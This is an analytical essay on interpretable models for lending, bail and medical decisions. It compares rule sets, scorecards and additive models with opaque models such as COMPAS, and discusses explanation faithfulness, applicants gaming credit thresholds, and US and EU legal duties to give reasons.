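Someone with pneumonia may care more about getting the right treatment than about reading the model used to choose it. Doctors already prescribe drugs whose workings they only partly understand, because trials have shown that the drugs help. On this view, institutions owe people good decisions, and good results are enough evidence that a model provides them.

That objection is serious in medicine, where a trial can compare patients treated with and without the model's help, but weaker in lending and bail. A bank doesn't learn whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, and a court doesn't learn what a detained defendant would have done if released, so neither can easily check these decisions against results. Both also work from records that contain mistakes, and often only the person concerned can spot them.

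Rudin illustrates how common such mistakes could be with COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that uses more than 130 factors. If staff enter each of 130 factors wrongly 1% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, the share of forms with at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99^130, or about 73%. With three entries it would be 3%. The FICO rule set has only three inputs, but its advantage is smaller than this suggests, because one of them, the external risk estimate, is a score that someone else calculated, and an applicant can't see a mistake inside it.

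A reader can also see what a short model leaves out. According to Rudin, COMPAS does not include the seriousness of the current crime, and judges are supposed to account for it themselves, though many may not know this. A judge who had the rules on one page would see that the seriousness of the crime was not among them.

### When a second method supplies the reasons

Rudin argues that an explanation of an opaque model can't be completely faithful, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace it. If an explanation agrees with the model for 90% of people, it is wrong about one person in ten, and we don't know which people those are.

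Even an explanation that makes the right predictions can give the wrong reasons. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that used race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race, since age and criminal history are correlated with race and could produce the same pattern. Explanations of different cases can also contradict each other. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* found that Anchor, a popular program that explains opaque models with rules, can produce rules that apply to the same case but predict different classes.

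But the argument that explanations must be unfaithful assumes that an explanation is a second model meant to copy the whole of the first, whereas an applicant needs a true statement about one decision. "You would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt" is such a statement, and the bank can check it by running the opaque model again with the lower debt. Rudin doesn't dispute that such statements can be true, but objects that the smallest change that would reverse a decision differs from person to person, and that someone who knows a relevant fact outside the database still can't tell how much weight to give it.

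Rudin and Shaposhnik (2019) offer a partial remedy in *Globally-Consistent Rule-Based Summary-Explanations for Machine Learning Models*. They address a common failure in which a lender tells an applicant they were refused because their credit history was ten years or less, even though others with histories just as short got credit. Their method looks for a rule that fits the refused applicant but fits nobody in the lender's past data who got credit.

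Suppose an opaque model refuses applicant G, who has an estimate of 68, a burden of 70% and 12 accounts. The candidate conditions for a rule explaining the refusal are "estimate ≤ 69", "burden > 63%" and "accounts ≤ 15". The lender's data include one approved applicant who differs from G only in having an estimate above 69, and another who differs only in having a burden below 63%. The rule must exclude both applicants, so it needs the conditions on the estimate and the burden. If no approved applicant meets both conditions, the lender can truthfully tell G that the model refused everyone on file with an estimate of at most 69 and a burden above 63%. Finding the shortest such rule is NP-hard in general, but Rudin and Shaposhnik found rules for models of the FICO data quickly enough for practical use.

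The rule is guaranteed only for the data on file, so the next applicant could be an exception. It may also mention a column that the model never used. Rudin and Shaposhnik accept this, and call their rules "summary-explanations" to avoid suggesting otherwise. But Regulation B, the US rule on notices of credit refusal, requires lenders to give reasons that accurately describe the factors they actually considered, according to the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. A rule that mentions an unused column could therefore be unusable in a refusal letter, even if it holds for every past applicant.

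So the danger of false explanations is greatest for methods that approximate the model and least for statements the lender can test on the model itself.

### The price in accuracy

Rudin's strongest example happens to be a rule set. It comes from CORELS, an algorithm that learns decision lists, and predicts that a defendant will be arrested within two years if

1. age is 18 to 20 AND male; OR
2. age is 21 to 23 AND 2 to 3 prior offences; OR
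3. more than 3 prior offences.

All the rules predict arrest, so their order doesn't matter. The model has a complexity of 8, and its error rates on data from Broward County, Florida, were similar to those of COMPAS.

This shows that a short rule set can match one opaque product, but COMPAS is a weak baseline because experts designed it without machine learning. The rule set also has a flaw like the one in the FICO model. For a woman with three prior offences, the rule set predicts "no arrest" at age 20, "arrest" at 21 and "no arrest" again at 24. Rudin (2025) writes in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that a model of reoffending should show risk falling with age and then levelling off.

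The 2025 essay also limits the claim about accuracy to tabular problems with noisy outcomes. It says that sparse models perform about as well as opaque ones on most of these problems, and that neural networks "haven't made a dent" in many of them. The statement about neural networks is now outdated, because they lead the TabArena benchmark. For the claim about sparse models, the comparisons in the section on accuracy show a small loss on credit data and a much larger one across a broad mix of problems.

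Other writers on interpretability also expect the accuracy gap between readable and more complex models to vary. *Transparent AI* (2025) predicts larger gaps on data with many columns or complex non-linear relationships. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) defends readable models but concedes that simple scores and rules may not be accurate enough on complex medical data. *Improving Explanations* (2026) calls the trade-off itself contentious, partly because researchers have no objective measure of interpretability.

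Rudin also replies with evidence from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Readable models let the team discuss the results with engineers, who helped them correct the data and drop false assumptions. These changes improved the predictions far more than switching algorithms would have. This is a useful lesson, but it doesn't settle which model to deploy, because a bank could use a readable model to clean its data and then train an opaque one on the cleaned data. Rudin reports that the team's most accurate models were sparse, but this was one project with unusually messy records.

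The accuracy claim also supports some readable models better than others. Rudin lists sparse decision trees and sparse generalized additive models as sufficient for most noisy problems, and scorecards as enough for many applications, but does not list OR-of-ANDs rule sets. The theory behind the claim applies only if the simple class of models can closely approximate the complex one. Short rule sets approximate it poorly when many small risks add up, as they probably do in heart disease.

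Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model if a readable one performs equally well. On the FICO data the forest was slightly more accurate than the rule sets, so under a strict reading the bank could keep the forest. A regulator would have to say how much accuracy a bank must give up for readability, and a figure that suits home loans may not suit intensive care. Rudin also makes a weaker proposal, that organisations using opaque models should report how accurate readable ones are on the same task. This requires no such figure, and the reports would give regulators the evidence to set one later.

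### Scorecards and additive models

Grant that a lender or a court should use a readable model. Rule sets then have to compete with two well-established alternatives.

A scorecard gives points for each condition and adds them up. Rudin prints one that an algorithm called RiskSLIM learned for predicting arrest within three years of release:

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| At least 2 prior arrests | 1 |
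| At least 5 prior arrests | 1 |
| A prior arrest for a local ordinance offence | 1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

The total corresponds to a risk of 11.9% at −1 point, 26.9% at 0, 50.0% at 1, 73.1% at 2, 88.1% at 3 and 95.3% at 4.

Suppose a parole board flags everyone with at least 2 points. The shortest rule set that makes the same decisions has five rules:

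1. at least 5 prior arrests AND under 40; OR
2. at least 2 prior arrests AND a local ordinance arrest AND under 40; OR
3. at least 2 prior arrests AND aged 18 to 24; OR
4. a local ordinance arrest AND aged 18 to 24; OR
5. at least 5 prior arrests AND a local ordinance arrest.

The rule set has 11 conditions where the scorecard has five, and it no longer shows the level of risk. If the board decides to flag only people with at least 3 points, it can change one number on the scorecard, but it has to replace all the rules in the rule set with three new ones.

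Scorecards have the opposite weakness with conditions that matter only in combination. No scorecard on the four conditions a, b, c and d can reproduce the rule set (a AND b) OR (c AND d) from the comparison with decision trees. If one could, with a cut-off of t points, a and b together would score at least t, and so would c and d, so all four would total at least 2t. But a and c together would score less than t, and so would b and d, so all four would total less than 2t, which is a contradiction. To make the same decisions, someone would have to add a line for a combination, such as "a AND b", and the scorecard would then contain a rule.

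A generalized additive model replaces the points with a curve for each column:

log-odds of default = b + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + … + f_p(x_p),

where f_j(x_j) is the contribution of column j. A reader can look at each curve separately. The curve for age can fall steeply at first and then flatten, which a straight line can't do. But the curves still only add up, so this model also needs extra terms for combinations of columns.

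The curves can keep information that thresholds lose. Lumadjeng and colleagues measured this on a dataset of 30,000 credit card customers. On a scale where random guessing scores about 0.22, their equation scored 0.377 with the original numbers. A scorecard that replaced each number with a yes/no condition scored 0.303, and a simple count of conditions scored 0.334. They set every threshold at the median instead of optimising it, so a well-designed scorecard or rule set would probably lose less. For predicting numbers, such as the size of a financial loss, Billa and colleagues found that explainable boosting machines, a type of additive model, were among the best of sixteen readable methods.

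The choice therefore depends on the decision:

| Decision | Best fit | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility for a loan scheme, a benefit or a medical test | Rule set | The answer is yes or no, and conditions matter in combination |
| Bail, parole or priority for treatment | Scorecard | Staff need a level of risk, can add it up by hand and can move the cut-off |
| The interest rate on a loan, or care that should vary gradually with risk | Additive model | A small difference between people should make a small difference to the result |

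In bail decisions, a yes-or-no prediction can give a judge too little information. Rudin objects to opaque models partly because judges can't combine them with facts outside the database. When a rule set predicts "will reoffend", the judge can see which facts the rules used, but not whether the risk is 55% or 95%, so the judge can't tell how much a steady job or a supportive family should count against the prediction. A court could print each rule's precision beside it to give a rough level of risk, but everyone covered by the same rule would still get the same figure.

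Newer models may weaken the case for all three. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (2026) presents a model that fits a separate linear score to each case and shows how much each column contributed. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) discusses models whose predictions depend explicitly on similar past cases. Both approaches give people information about each decision, but neither lets them read the whole model on one page. The linear model's column contributions, for example, don't explain how the program arrived at the weights for that case.

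### Thresholds and gaming

The FICO rules reject an applicant with 30 satisfactory accounts, an estimate of 72 and a $10,000 credit card limit if the card balance is $6,400, but approve the same applicant if it is $6,300. Anyone who knows the rules can borrow $100 from a friend, pay it towards the card and apply the next day, with hardly any change in their risk of default.

Companies argue for keeping models secret so that people can't game them. Rudin replies that a system people can game was probably badly designed, and that whatever improves a credit score ought to improve creditworthiness. This argument holds for some conditions, since someone who brings a card balance down and keeps it down is a safer borrower. It doesn't hold for a condition like "no credit enquiries in the past six months", which an applicant can meet simply by waiting.

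Even a well-chosen condition has a sharp threshold that applicants can exploit. Under a rule set, a $100 drop in card balance can turn a refusal into an approval, while a lender that used a smooth additive model to set interest rates would give only a tiny discount for the same change. Keeping the rules secret only partly prevents this, because refusal letters have to name the main factors and applicants can share what they learn. A lender has good reason not to publish exact thresholds for fraud detection, where people adapt quickly and on purpose. For ordinary lending, it could publish the rules but average the card balance over several months, so that paying down the card with a one-day loan from a friend would make little difference.

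### Rules in use and rules in tests

Doctors already use rule sets, although people rather than algorithms usually write the final version. In 1992 Ian Stiell and colleagues in Ottawa published rules, developed from patient data, for deciding which ankle injuries need an X-ray. A patient with pain near the ankle bones should have one if the outer ankle bone is tender at its tip or back edge, OR the inner one is, OR the patient couldn't take four steps just after the injury AND still couldn't in the emergency department. In a controlled study two years later, ankle X-rays fell by 28% at a hospital that adopted the rules and rose by 2% at one that didn't. The decision suits a rule set well because the doctor either orders the X-ray or doesn't.

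Some lenders also use simple refusal rules. The CFPB's commentary describes credit systems that automatically refuse an applicant because of a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, a bad history with the same lender or being a minor. Joining these facts with OR gives a rule set with one condition per rule. The commentary also describes lenders that combine a scoring system with a person's judgement, so a rule set may be only one stage of a decision.

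Scorecards are much more common than rule sets for estimating risk. Rudin says doctors have developed hundreds of them, and traces their use in criminal justice back to 1928. Some US courts, including New Jersey's, use a published scorecard called the Public Safety Assessment when deciding on pretrial release.

The evidence for rule sets learned by the algorithms in earlier sections comes instead from tests on existing FICO, COMPAS and census records. None of those studies reports that a bank or court used the resulting rules on real people. Some may have, since lenders rarely publish their models, but there is no published record of how such rules perform when applicants react to them, staff override them or the economy changes.

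*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) also used past records to test readable rules, which help allocate kidneys from deceased donors and leave some cases undecided. Its test data covered 21,574 kidneys. Where the rules were most certain, they made essentially no more errors than boosted trees, and most of the extra errors came from less certain cases. The approach suggests a compromise in which rules settle the clear cases and a person or a more complex model takes the rest. The patients with the hardest cases would then get less transparent decisions.

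### Relying too much on what one can read

People may stop checking a model that looks sensible. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* warns that its own readable output could "lend unwarranted confidence to automated decisions", though it gives no data on how often this happens.

The best evidence is still the house-price experiment described earlier, in which people who could see a model's workings were worse at catching a large mistake. It didn't test rule sets, so it doesn't show whether a two-line rule set would have the same effect.

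Understanding a rule does little to protect people from choosing a poor model, because the rule's text doesn't show how often it is wrong. Lumadjeng and colleagues tested whether people understood how a stated condition affected the prediction, and 92% to 100% of the answers were right for every form of the model. Yet many of these people preferred forms that were far worse at finding defaulters, as the section on readers described.

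Researchers who test rule sets with loan officers should count separately how often officers reject correct predictions and how often they follow wrong ones. Suppose a model is right about 72 of 100 applicants. Without seeing the rules, an officer follows the model in 60 of the 72 cases where it is right and 20 of the 28 where it is wrong, which makes 12 + 20 = 32 errors. When shown the rules, the officer follows it in 68 and 27 of those cases, which makes 4 + 27 = 31 errors. Overall accuracy barely changes, but the officer now catches only one of the model's mistakes instead of eight. If those mistakes fall mainly on one group of applicants, that group loses most of the protection the officer's review gave it.

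A lender can reduce this risk by having someone other than the loan officer check the rules for faults before anyone uses them. The lender can also print each rule's precision next to the rule.

### What the law asks for

The main US and EU rules on automated decisions require reasons, information or human oversight, but none requires an interpretable model. Readable models make some of these duties easier to meet.

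Under Regulation B, a US lender that refuses credit must state specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* says the statement must give the principal reasons, and that it isn't enough to cite internal policies or a failure to reach a qualifying score on the lender's own system. The commentary adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and that the lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, the lender can cite "length of residence" without saying it was too short. A lender can therefore comply without giving a sufficient reason or a contrastive explanation.

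The refused applicants in the section on explanations show how this could work in practice. For D, the lender could name the number of satisfactory accounts and the external risk estimate. E's refusal has two sufficient reasons, which together involve accounts, estimate and burden. Since the lender may not leave out a principal reason, the safest course is to name all three. C's case is harder because the estimate alone settles the refusal. The estimate is the rule set's most important input, but it is an outside score that isn't readable the way the rules are. A truthful letter would name only that score, and C would learn almost nothing about what went wrong.

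The commentary was written with scorecards in mind. It suggests naming the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average, and it accepts other methods that give substantially similar results. This advice is hard to apply to a rule set, which gives no points for separate factors. The passage on automatic refusals fits better because it requires the lender to disclose the specific fact that triggered the refusal, and this is another reason to write out the refusal rules.

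US regulators have become less demanding in other ways. In 2022 the CFPB told lenders that an algorithm's complexity didn't excuse them from giving specific reasons, and in 2023 it issued further guidance on the reasons lenders give when they use AI. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, but the duty to give reasons still applies because it is in the regulation itself. According to *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, an amendment that took effect on 21 July 2026 removed the "effects test", under which a lender could break the rule with a neutral-looking policy that harmed one group more than others. The summary lists no change to the duty to give reasons.

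According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), from 1 January 2027 banks in Colorado must disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show people all the data the AI used to refuse them, and let them correct mistakes. If a model uses only three columns, the bank has just three values to show each person it refuses.

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Rudin complained in 2018 that it was unclear whether such explanations had to be accurate. The EU's Court of Justice largely answered this on 27 February 2025, in a case about the credit assessment firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of the firm's automated assessment. The court held that she was entitled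 to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. If a company claims that this would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

The ruling doesn't clearly favour readable models. The court said that a complex formula, or a detailed description of every step, would not be a concise and intelligible explanation. It suggested that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. This is close to a contrastive explanation, which a lender can compute for an opaque model. The two FICO rules would probably satisfy the court if the lender also told the applicant which one came closer to being met, but a list of twenty-two rules without comment might not.

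The EU's AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, along with several uses in policing and the courts. Providers must make high-risk systems transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it properly. People must be able to oversee the system, and the Act mentions their tendency to rely on it too much. The Act also gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. A lender could meet these requirements with an opaque model and good documentation.

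The Act's high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act has no general exemption for readable models. Rules written entirely by people fall outside its definition of an AI system, but a bank that learns two rules from its loan records is using machine learning and should expect the same duties as a bank that uses a neural network.
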